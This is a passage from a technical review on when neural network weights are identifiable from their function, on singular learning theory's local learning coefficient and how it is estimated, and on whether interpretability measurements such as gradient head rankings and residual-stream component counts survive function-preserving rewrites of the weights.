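The function has three bends, which meet at the point (1, 0). The bend along x₂ = 0 comes from the first layer in A and the second layer in B, while the bend along x₁ − x₂ = 1 comes from the second layer in A and the first in B. A correct account of which quantities A computes first would therefore differ from a correct account for B.

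### How often do random networks have hidden symmetries?

Functional dimension is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. Researchers estimate it by running the network on many inputs and calculating how much each output responds to a small change in each weight. These responses form a table with one row per output and one column per weight, and the functional dimension is the largest rank (number of independent columns) that such a table can have. Each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The two-neuron network from the opening section has four weights and a functional dimension of 2, one for the slope on each side of zero.

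Grigsby and colleagues estimated functional dimension for 5,000 random initialisations of each of several architectures. Their largest network with three hidden layers had 15 inputs, 15 neurons per layer and one output. It has 735 weights and biases and 45 hidden neurons, so its maximum is 690, and they tested it on 69,000 random inputs. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum:

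| Inputs and neurons per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The share falls with depth. It rises with width if the number of inputs also grows, but it fell slightly when the researchers kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers. They suggest that borders are more likely to cross when there are more inputs, and that deeper networks contain more neurons that are always off and more layers that erase earlier bends.

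If a network has the maximum functional dimension, its weights cannot vary continuously near their current values without changing the function, apart from the changes already set aside. Distant weights could still compute the same function, such as a version with reversed neurons, because functional dimension measures only small changes.

### What the theorems of 2023 and 2026 cover

Grigsby and colleagues also prove that if no layer of a fully connected ReLU network is narrower than its input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Their proof relies on a version of Rolnick and Kording's theorem to which Ramakrishnan's reversed neurons are a counterexample. Grillo and Montúfar add that the construction does not appear to guarantee that later layers leave the necessary bends visible. The conclusion still holds for networks with at least two inputs, because Grillo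 and Montúfar's own theorem covers these architectures and many more.

By their theorem, every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that are identifiable up to order and scale. Any sufficiently small change to a setting in this set gives another identifiable setting. The maximum functional dimension therefore equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

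The proof starts by constructing a suitable network. In a chosen part of its input space, each layer has nearly parallel borders that do not meet, and every border of the next layer crosses all of them. At least one neuron per layer is on at every input there, so no layer erases an earlier bend. These properties still hold after small changes to the weights. For almost all weights, the function alone also shows which bend at each crossing belongs to the earlier layer. Any other typical network with the same function must therefore have the same crossings, and Rolnick and Kording's method recovers the same weights. Requiring typical weights also determines the missing signs, because reversing neurons takes an exact cancellation. The remaining case is atypical weights, which have exact coincidences. These form a lower-dimensional set, so they can produce only a thin set of functions, and excluding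 those functions still leaves an open region.

Grillo and Montúfar also show that ruling out unnecessary neurons is not enough to make the function fix the weights in ReLU networks, as it is in Sussmann's tanh networks. Some ReLU architectures have an open region of networks that are as small as their function allows but still have at least two dimensions of hidden freedom. This holds for any architecture with two or more hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output. The freedom comes from two always-on neurons, which add no bends but are needed to compute the function. The same architecture can also contain a region where the function does fix the weights.

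Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a complete answer for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. For almost all weights, such a network fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative input weights and a negative bias, so it is never on.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive input weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
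- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all its other input weights and its bias are negative, so the second layer erases a bend.

For these networks, then, the signs of the second-layer weights and biases are enough to determine whether they are identifiable. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the eleven signs of a second-layer neuron with ten inputs and a bias all match with probability 1 in 1,024. With ten such neurons, about 99% of random networks are identifiable. With 1,000, still fed by ten first-layer neurons, about 38% are, because each additional neuron is another chance for all eleven signs to match.

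No result this simple is known for deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a network two layers at a time can miss a symmetry.

### From the theorems to a trained network

A particular trained network may lack identifiable weights even if its architecture allows them. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the identifiable region exists but leave its size open, and it could be a tiny fraction of parameter space. The experiments and the sign-counting argument measure how common identifiable weights are among random networks, but training does not choose weights at random. It could switch neurons off permanently, or it could move a network out of a region with hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues leave the question of how functional dimension changes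 during training to future work. The theorems also concern fully connected ReLU networks, not transformers. The closest result for transformers, by Tran and colleagues, covers single attention layers and holds for almost all weights, but training could lead to the exceptions.

The theorems also assume that two networks agree on every possible input, which no dataset can establish. A neuron whose border lies outside the data, like neuron B on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, has the same freedom on that data as one that is always on or off everywhere, whatever the signs of its weights. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open problem, but a count gives a lower limit on the freedom. On 500 examples, the 735-weight network above produces 500 numbers, so small changes to its weights can change those numbers in at most 500 independent ways. That leaves at least 235 directions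 in which the outputs do not change to first order, and rescaling accounts for only 45 of them.

Language models usually have far more training examples than this count requires. But the proofs for ReLU networks rely on following bends in the function through a continuous input space, and a language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, which are only isolated points in such a space.

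## What are the degenerate directions of singular learning theory?

The identifiability theorems distinguish weights that compute exactly the same function from those that do not. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how much room there is, near a good setting of the weights, for other settings that do almost as well. The measure depends only on the loss, so it covers exact symmetries, hidden symmetries and settings that are nearly equivalent.

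### Regular and singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a statistical model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights changes the predictions to first order. The Fisher information matrix gives the size of the first-order change for each direction in parameter space, and the second condition requires this size to be above zero in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

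Neuron A of the two-neuron network, which contributes 3·ReLU(2x), fails both. For positive x, raising its input weight by a small amount δ adds 3xδ to the output, and raising its output weight by δ adds 2xδ. If we raise the input weight by 2δ and lower the output weight by 3δ, the changes cancel, so the Fisher matrix gives zero in the direction (2, −3), which is the direction of rescaling. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the matrix has such a zero direction at every nontrivial weight setting of a feedforward ReLU network.

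The distinction matters when statisticians compare models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for this, adds a penalty of (d/2)·log n to the loss of a model with d parameters and n examples. Its derivation assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as it does in a regular model. With millions of weights, the penalty is so large that, as Murfet and colleagues note, the criterion would almost never favor a deep network. Watanabe's corrected penalty is λ·log n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

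### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that Watanabe calls the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the volume by (1/100)^λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, so many nearby weights do almost as well.

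Four small examples show how this works. In each, the minimum loss is zero and the weights lie between −1 and 1.

- For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. So λ = 1.
- For the loss w₁², the second weight has no effect. The region is a strip of width 2√ε and height 2, and λ = ½.
- For the loss w⁴ with a single weight, the region is an interval that reaches ε^¼ on either side of zero, and λ = ¼.
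- For the loss w₁²w₂², the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. If |w₁| is below √ε, then w₂ can take any value, and otherwise |w₂| must stay below √ε/|w₁|. Integrating over w₁ gives an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½·log 1/ε). So λ = ½, with a logarithmic factor (m = 2).

| Loss | V(ε) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 2ε^¼ | 0.63 | 0.20 | ¼ |
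| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε·(1 + ½·log 1/ε) | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ (m = 2) |

The last loss can arise from a single linear neuron with input weight w₁ and output weight w₂, which computes w₁w₂x. If the target output is always zero and x² averages 1, the mean squared error is w₁²w₂². The error is zero when either weight is zero, so the best solutions form two crossing lines.

### Why flat directions of the Hessian are not enough

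Counting the directions with no curvature would be simpler. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank at a minimum is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and constant in all the others, λ is half the rank. Half the rank is the correct λ for the first two losses in the table, whose Hessians have ranks 2 and 1.

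For the other two losses, w⁴ and w₁²w₂², every second derivative at the origin is zero. Half the Hessian's rank is therefore 0, as if the loss didn't depend on the weights at all. But moving the single weight to 0.5 raises w⁴ to 0.0625. For w₁²w₂², either weight can move alone from the origin without raising the loss, but moving both to 0.5 also raises it to 0.0625. The Hessian at the origin has two flat directions, but it doesn't capture that once one weight has moved, moving the other raises the loss.

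Half the rank is only a lower bound on λ. According to *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), an isolated direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ if the loss rises as the power 2k of the distance, so a quadratic direction contributes ½, a quartic one ¼ and a sixth-power one ⅙. Crossings need a more general method called resolution of singularities, which changes coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers and then reads λ from the exponents. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and the area element into |u| du dv. The area element has power 1 in u and the loss has power 2, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. A suitable change of coordinates always exists, but finding one for a large network is not feasible.

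### The local learning coefficient

A network's loss has many minima, and researchers want to study the one that training found. Lau and colleagues therefore measure only the volume inside a small ball around a particular local minimum. The exponent that describes how this volume scales is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In a regular model with d parameters, the LLC is d/2 at every minimum, so twice the LLC serves as an effective number of parameters.

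A smooth, reversible change of coordinates on the weights does not change the LLC. Suppose neuron A's input and output weights only need to multiply to 6, so the loss is (w_in·w_out − 6)². At the weights (2, 3), the second derivatives along the two axes add up to 26. Rescaling the neuron to (20, 0.3) raises that sum to about 800, although the function is the same. The LLC is ½ at both points, because the solutions form a smooth curve and one direction leads away from it. Changing coordinates can change the volume of the region with loss below a fixed ε, but not the rate at which that volume shrinks as ε approaches zero.

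Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive exact LLCs for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. In their formula, a neuron with d input weights and p output weights normally adds d + p − 1 effective parameters, one fewer than its number of weights because of rescaling. The total cannot exceed the number of independent coefficients in the functions that the network can compute. With two inputs and one output, those functions have the form ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂², with three coefficients, so a network with ten neurons has 30 weights but typically only three effective parameters. Rescaling accounts for 10 of the 27 missing parameters, and trade-offs between neurons account for the rest.

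Degenerate solutions also have an advantage in Bayesian learning, which updates a probability distribution over weights with each example. After n examples, the probability near a solution depends mainly on n times its average loss plus λ·log n, where λ is its LLC, and a lower total means a higher probability. Suppose solution P has an average loss 0.001 lower than solution Q's but an LLC 50 higher. With 100,000 examples, P's lower loss reduces its total by 100 relative to Q's, but its higher LLC adds about 576, so Q is more probable. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and 691, so P is more probable. Training by gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and Lau and colleagues only suspect that it also favors degenerate solutions in this way.

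### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The estimator starts at the trained weights w*, wanders among nearby weights, and records how much higher the loss is on average. It draws weights w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the loss on n training examples, β is 1/log n, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

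We can see why this works by ignoring the pull and writing t for nβ. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, the volume of weights with a loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler multiplies this volume by exp(−tε), which favours low loss. The average of ε is then λ/t, and multiplying by t gives λ. A steep quadratic direction and a shallow one both contribute ½ to λ, because the sampler moves less far along the steep one.

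Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) supplies the theory behind the formula. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) to make the method fast enough for large networks. Each SGLD step follows the gradient on a small batch of data and adds random noise. They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions and are the most realistic networks whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates matched the theory in networks of up to 100 million weights.

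### Limits of the estimate

The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. According to Lau and colleagues, steps that are too small keep the sampler close to its starting point and give an underestimate, while steps that are too large give an overestimate or make the numbers overflow. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones. Too strong a pull toward the trained weights hides the shape of the loss. It is still a conjecture that the version with the pull measures the same quantity as the definition.

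No theorem guarantees that the sampler converges. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that deep linear networks of two or more layers violate this assumption. In their tests, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Samplers that adapt their step size to each weight were more reliable overall but overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. With badly chosen step sizes, plain SGLD could also return a plausible but wrong number without any warning.

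An early experiment by Murfet and colleagues suggests that estimates of the learning coefficient can be far too low. Their network had two inputs, five hidden ReLU neurons and 21 weights, and a network of the same size generated the target function. Subtracting the five rescalings leaves 16 constrained directions, and the coefficient is half that number, 8. They estimated about 0.56 from 1,000 examples and concluded that the loss near the solution isn't quadratic. However, each neuron in the target network bends the function along its own line, so small weight changes can alter the function in 16 independent ways. The Hessian at the target weights therefore has rank 16, and the coefficient there cannot be below 8. The low estimate probably reflects quite different weights that fit the 1,000 noisy examples nearly as well.

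In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found further difficulties when they studied single heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions determined the estimate by itself. They also calculated the quadratic part of the estimate without sampling. It kept growing as they made the distribution favour low loss more strongly, rising about sixteenfold over a hundredfold increase in that preference. The curvatures in different directions varied continuously from large to tiny, with no gap between constrained and free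 directions.

Comparing LLCs between models is safer than interpreting an LLC's absolute value. Lau and colleagues compare LLCs only between models that share a context, such as models that differ in learning rate alone.

### Behavioural loss and the effective parameter count

Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) set out to fix three drawbacks of the LLC for interpretability. Weights with equal training loss can compute different functions, training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and taking ε to zero ignores weights that compute nearly the same function.

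Computing the LLC with the behavioural loss instead of the training loss solves the first two problems. Weights that change any output on the dataset no longer count as equally good, and the original weights are always a minimum, however badly they perform. Matching every output is at least as strict as matching the average loss, so the behavioural LLC is at least as high as the ordinary one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also replaces the training loss, using a measure of how much two networks' predicted probabilities differ, so that its method works far from a minimum.

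For the third problem, they keep ε at a chosen size and measure the slope of the volume there:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

The effective parameter count is 2λ(ε), computed with the behavioural loss. The single-weight loss c²w² + w⁴, with small c, illustrates how λ(ε) depends on scale. For large ε the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^¼ and λ(ε) is ¼. For small ε the quadratic term dominates, and λ(ε) is ½.

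The exponent changes where the two terms are equal. Setting c²w² = w⁴ gives |w| = c, where each term is c⁴, so the threshold is ε ≈ c⁴, or 0.0001 for c = 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues print c^¼, which would be 0.56. They also give the small-ε volume as 2√ε/c², but c²w² < ε means |w| < √ε/c, so the volume is 2√ε/c. Neither slip affects the two exponents.

An exact calculation confirms the threshold. Solving c²w² + w⁴ = ε for w² gives w² = (√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²)/2, and V(ε) is 2|w|. Differentiating its logarithm gives

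λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

This depends only on the ratio of ε to c⁴. For c = 0.1:

| ε | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (printed threshold) | 0.252 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 (c⁴) | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The same weight counts as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on how much error, ε, we tolerate. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, they suggest setting ε close to the variance between the networks.

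### Three sources of degeneracy inside a network

Bushnaq and colleagues also trace the freedom to features of a network's computation, and they use the result to build an interpretability method called the interaction basis. When the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer changes slightly, the output's response on a given input is the activation of j multiplied by the gradient at i. That gradient is the output's response to a small change in i's weighted sum. If either the activations or the gradients of a layer are linearly dependent across the whole dataset, some small weight changes can be combined so that their effects on the output cancel.

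A small network shows all three sources. Take

y = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0

with the data x = 1, 2 and 3. It has seven parameters: two input weights, two hidden biases, two output weights and an output bias of 0. Both neurons fire on all the data, where the network computes 11x + 5.

**Linearly dependent activations.** On the data, the first activation is 2x and the second is x + 1, so the first equals twice the second minus 2. The constant counts as an activation that is always 1, with the bias as its weight. If we add t to the first output weight, subtract 2t from the second and add 2t to the output bias, the changes cancel. Each such linear relation gives one free direction for every neuron in the next layer, because each neuron's incoming weights can be changed separately. If a relation holds only approximately, moving in that direction changes the loss slightly. For example, if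 a combination of activations has a typical size of 0.01, changing its weight by 1 raises the loss by about 0.0001.

**Linearly dependent gradients.** If the output depends on two neurons' weighted sums only through 3 times the first plus 5 times the second, we can add 5q to the first sum and subtract 3q from the second without changing the output. Here q is any small linear combination of x and a constant. Each linear relation among the gradients gives one free direction for every neuron in the preceding layer, counting the constant as a neuron. Gradients describe only first-order changes, so some directions that look free are not. For example, at the crossing point of w₁²w₂², where both weights are zero, the gradient and the activation are also zero, but moving both weights away from zero increases w₁²w₂².

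**Neurons that fire on the same inputs.** Two ReLU neurons can be mixed like a pair of always-on neurons if they merely switch on and off together on the data. Adding the second neuron's weighted sum to the first and reducing the second output weight from 5 to 2 gives

y = 3·ReLU(3x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x + 1)

which still equals 16, 27 and 38 on the data. A block of s such neurons gives s² free directions, including the s ordinary rescalings, provided that their weighted sums are linearly independent on the data. If they are not, the dimension of the space they span replaces s. Attention heads behave similarly. Two heads with identical attention patterns on the data can exchange information through their value and output matrices. For heads of dimension 128, this adds 2 × 128² = 32,768 directions to the 16,384 that each head has anyway.

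| Source | Free directions | In the small network |
|---|---|---|
| A linear relation among activations | One per neuron in the next layer | 1 |
| A linear relation among gradients | One per neuron in the preceding layer | 2 |
| s neurons that fire on the same inputs | s² | 4 |

The last column adds up to 7, but the network has only five free directions, because two numbers, the slope 11 and the intercept 5, determine its behaviour on the data. The two gradient directions are among the four that come from mixing the neurons, so they are counted twice. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this double counting, and do not expect the three sources to account for all the degeneracy in a real network.

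### Why this degeneracy is wider than symmetry

The freedom to mix the two neurons above depends on the data, unlike a weight-space symmetry. At x = −0.5 only the second neuron fires, and the original network outputs 2.5 while the mixed one outputs 1. Adding this input to the dataset removes the freedom without changing the network. An LLC therefore depends on both the network and the dataset, and a narrow dataset can make a network look more degenerate than it is on the inputs it later receives.

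Degeneracy can also be approximate. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the loss unchanged, but moving in a direction with tiny curvature raises it slightly, and whether that direction counts as free depends on ε. Shirodkar distinguishes directions in which the Fisher information vanishes at the solution from "sloppy" ones, in which it is small but not zero. The curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gap between small and large values, so any boundary between free and constrained directions is partly the researcher's choice.

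Finally, moving along a flat direction of the training loss can change the function, even on the data. Suppose a dataset consists of one input that appears twice, once with the label 0 and once with the label 10, and the loss is the mean absolute error. A network that predicts 3 has errors of 3 and 7, so its loss is 5. Every other prediction from 0 to 10 gives the same loss, including 7, but the behavioural loss between the networks that predict 3 and 7 is 16. Lau and colleagues note that the theory normally assumes that all the best weights give the same predictions. This holds automatically if some weights reproduce the true distribution of the data exactly, but they consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, describe weights whose training loss is within ε of the trained network's as "almost equivalent" to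 it. By this standard, the two networks in the example are almost equivalent for every ε, although their predictions differ on the only input in the dataset.

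## Do interpretability results change when only the weights are rewritten?

Exact symmetries let researchers test an interpretability method without knowing the right answer. They rewrite a trained network's weights without changing its function, run the same analysis on both versions, and compare the results. Since both versions give the same output on every input, any difference in the results comes from how the weights are written.

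An early form of this test concerned attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that these methods should give identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, and showed that two popular methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), can give different ones.

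One LRP rule passes credit back only through neurons that raise the output. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons computes ReLU(x₁) + 4·ReLU(x₂) − 4·ReLU(x₂). At (1, 1) the neurons contribute 1, 4 and −4. The rule ignores the −4 and gives 80% of the credit to x₂, which has no effect on the output. Deleting the two cancelling neurons leaves the function unchanged, but x₁ then gets all the credit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added such cancelling neurons to VGG19, an image classifier, and nearly all the credit moved to parts of the image that could not influence the output.

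### Which claims have to pass

Rewriting a network's weights without changing its function cannot make a true claim about that function false, but it can make a true claim about the particular weights false. For example, it can change which weights are too large to store in eight bits and what effect the next training step has.

Some claims about mechanisms should hold after the weights are rewritten, while others may change. "Head 5 copies names" should still hold after a change of basis inside the head, or after the heads are reordered, as long as we keep track of which one used to be head 5. But some rewrites move a computation to another layer, as in the two ReLU networks whose bends came from opposite layers, and these can legitimately change an account of what happens where. If a method's result changes under a rewrite that should not affect it, the result depends on an arbitrary choice,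 but this does not show that the mechanism itself is ambiguous.

### Gradients and the ranking of heads

Researchers often use gradients to rank the parts of a network by importance. A head ranks high if a small change to its weights would change the loss a lot. Kim measured how much rescaling the weights can change these rankings.

Suppose head A has one query weight of 2 and one key weight of 3. The loss depends only on their product and rises by 5 per unit increase in that product. The gradient is then 5 × 3 = 15 for the query weight and 5 × 2 = 10 for the key weight. Multiplying the query weight by 10 and dividing the key weight by 10 leaves the product at 6, but the query gradient falls to 1.5 and the key gradient rises to 100. Head B has two weights of 4 and the same rate, and we leave its weights unchanged.

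| | Query weight × gradient | Key weight × gradient | Size of the two gradients together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 × 15 = 30 | 3 × 10 = 30 | 18.0 |
| Head A, rewritten | 20 × 1.5 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 100.0 |
| Head B | 4 × 20 = 80 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 28.3 |

Ranking the heads' importance by gradient size puts head B above head A before the rewrite and below it after. Ranking them by the product of weight and gradient puts B first both times, because the factor of 10 cancels.

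Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size, provided that each head can be rescaled separately and none of the gradients is zero. Rescaling cannot shrink a head's gradient below a minimum size, which is 17.3 for head A, but it can make the gradient as large as we like, so we can always move one head above another in the ranking.

The main experiment covered 66 attention layers in classifiers for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Kim rescaled the heads of each layer by different factors, confirmed that no predicted label changed, and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. In the median layer, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three, and in some layers none did.

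Kim also removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients across each whole model. In the most extreme of 14 such comparisons, the two versions of a sentiment classifier each lost 22 heads, only four of which differed between them. After pruning, the version with rewritten weights classified 94.84% of the validation examples correctly, while the version with the original weights classified 50.92% correctly, which is close to chance. Using the original weights therefore does not guarantee a better ranking of heads.

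Kim chose these scaling factors to expose the problem, and smaller ones change the rankings less. Over 324 tests on one sentiment model, the average overlap of the top three heads was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with aggressive rescaling. The imbalance Kim measured in public models is even milder, so existing rankings are not necessarily this unstable. However, if a compression method has moved the weights along their orbit, the change affects any later step that ranks parts by gradient.

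Three alternatives gave the same top three heads in all 66 layers: removing each head and measuring the change in the output, multiplying the size of the weights by the size of their gradients, and balancing the paired matrices before computing gradients. The last two handle rescaling, but not every change of basis. For example, suppose a head's value matrix turns an input into the internal numbers (2, 1), and its output matrix weights them by (3, 1), giving 2·3 + 1·1 = 6 + 1 = 7. A change of basis can turn these into (3, 1) and (3, −2), which still gives 3·3 + 1·(−2) = 9 − 2 = 7. But deleting the second internal number would lower the result to 6 in the original version and raise it to 9 in the new one.

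Kim derives another gradient score, which rates the product of two matrices as a whole and does not change when the matrices are rewritten with the same product. It does not rate the internal numbers separately, because rewriting can change them. Gradients with respect to a network's inputs need no correction, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### Counting directions in the residual stream

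In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) tested a method for telling whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method uses activations rather than weights. It records the residual stream at each token of the document and finds the principal components, the main directions in which these vectors vary. It then keeps some of these components and measures how much of the answer's residual stream vectors lies along them. If this score is above a threshold, the document counts as containing the evidence.

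The method uses parallel analysis to decide how many directions to keep. It puts the stream vectors in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, then makes 50 copies with each column shuffled separately. This keeps the values in each column but breaks the correlations between columns. The method then finds the principal components of the real and shuffled tables. Starting from the largest, it keeps each real component whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the variances of the corresponding shuffled components, and stops at the first that does not.

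Karasan tested five language models, each with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion weights, on three kinds of questions, which were about financial filings, about scientific papers, or drew on several documents. Each model had 50 test questions of each kind, and each question came with one context that contained the evidence and one that did not. Karasan rotated each model's residual stream in five ways and adjusted the other weights to preserve the function, which gave 75 comparisons. The rotated models generated the same tokens as the originals on sample prompts.

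In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the contexts, and the decision about whether the context contained the evidence changed for 26%. The median change in the count was only 2, from a typical count of 39, but the threshold stayed fixed, so small changes in the score could reverse a decision. As a control, Karasan reran the method on four unrotated models with different random shuffles, which changed the count for 74 of 1,200 contexts and none of the decisions.

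#### Why the count depends on the coordinates

The full method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before looking for components. In a second control, Karasan skipped this step and only subtracted each coordinate's average. A rotation then leaves the variances of the real components (the observed spectrum) unchanged. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 contexts, so the change had to come from the shuffled tables.

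For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1. The real components then have the same variances. Shuffling keeps the variance of each column, so the largest shuffled component always has a variance of at least 4. The largest real component doesn't exceed this, so the method keeps no components.

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves the variances of the real components at 4 and 1, but both new coordinates have a variance of 2.5, and they are correlated. Shuffling removes the correlation, so with many tokens the shuffled components have variances close to 2.5. The largest real component now has a higher variance than its shuffled counterpart, so the method keeps one component. The data have the same structure before and after the rotation, but before it, the structure lies along a coordinate, where shuffling cannot remove it.

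Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation does not solve the problem. In the example, the first version's coordinates would still be uncorrelated, so its observed components would both have variance 1. The rotated version's coordinates would have a correlation of 0.6, so its observed components would have variances 1.6 and 0.4. The shuffled tables would now be similar, but the observed spectra would differ. Karasan did not determine how much of the full method's instability comes from this effect.

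A better way of shuffling would not fix this. Karasan proves that no comparison table made only from the data can at once preserve the distribution of each coordinate, remove the correlations between coordinates, and rotate with the data. A table that preserved each coordinate's distribution and rotated with the data would have to preserve the distribution along every direction, since a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate. The distributions along all directions determine the whole distribution, so the correlations would remain.

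Karasan also tried two scores that use only the lengths of the stream vectors and the angles between them, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by less than one part in ten million. Given a randomly chosen context with the evidence and one without, the original method ranked the right one higher about 70% of the time, and the two alternatives did so 70% and 71% of the time. The probability that the model assigned to the answer did nearly as well, at 69%, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer any of the internal scores over it.

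A similar problem affects probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that after the activations are rotated, a linear probe reading all the coordinates can still give exactly the same outputs if its weights are rotated too. A probe reading only a few coordinates can't always do this, because the rotation may spread the information over all the coordinates.

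Mazaheri used the rewriting test to rule out measurements before running the main experiments. The study used a Jacobian lens, which has one average matrix per layer summarising how that layer's residual stream affects the final one. Doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards, with compensating changes, doubled the diagonal of the matrix at layer 19, while no model output changed by more than 0.000014. Mazaheri therefore made no claims based on the size of the matrix and used the lens only to rank words, because the rescaling does not change the ranking. The check needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic changed the numbers by about 3%.

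### Quantities that pass

#### A head's combined matrices

Multiplying an attention head's matrices together removes its internal coordinates, as it does when matching separately trained models. The resulting query–key matrix W_QᵀW_K and value–output matrix W_O·W_V still change when the residual stream rotates. Multiplying them by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables with one row and one column per token, and these tables stay the same under the rotation.

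Elhage and colleagues used such tables to read the behaviour of one-layer transformers without MLPs directly from their weights. One table shows which tokens a head attends to, and the other shows which next tokens it then makes more likely. The tables also explain some of these models' mistakes. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because where it attends and what it predicts are computed separately. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) uses the query–key matrices to measure how much a model's heads differ, since comparing raw weights could make similar heads look different.

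*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* treats the two combined matrices as the canonical representation of a head. This is not quite enough with RoPE, because W_QᵀW_K gives the attention score only at distance zero, and two heads that share it can have different scores at other distances. The combined matrices also depend on how the layer is divided into heads, and that division is not unique. We can split a head into two that attend to the same tokens, one with 30% of the original value–output matrix and the other with 70%, without changing the layer's function. Researchers also still need to summarise the matrices, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each one expands into a token-by-token table with 2.5 billion entries.

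#### A geometric invariant of attention

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, summarises one aspect of a RoPE head in a single number:

ρ = average over distances Δ = 1, 2, 4, … of ‖W_Qᵀ(R_Δ − I)W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²

Here R_Δ is the rotation that RoPE applies at distance Δ, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how much the query–key matrix changes with distance, and the denominator measures its size at distance zero. If ρ is zero, the distance between two tokens does not affect their score at any of the distances averaged over.

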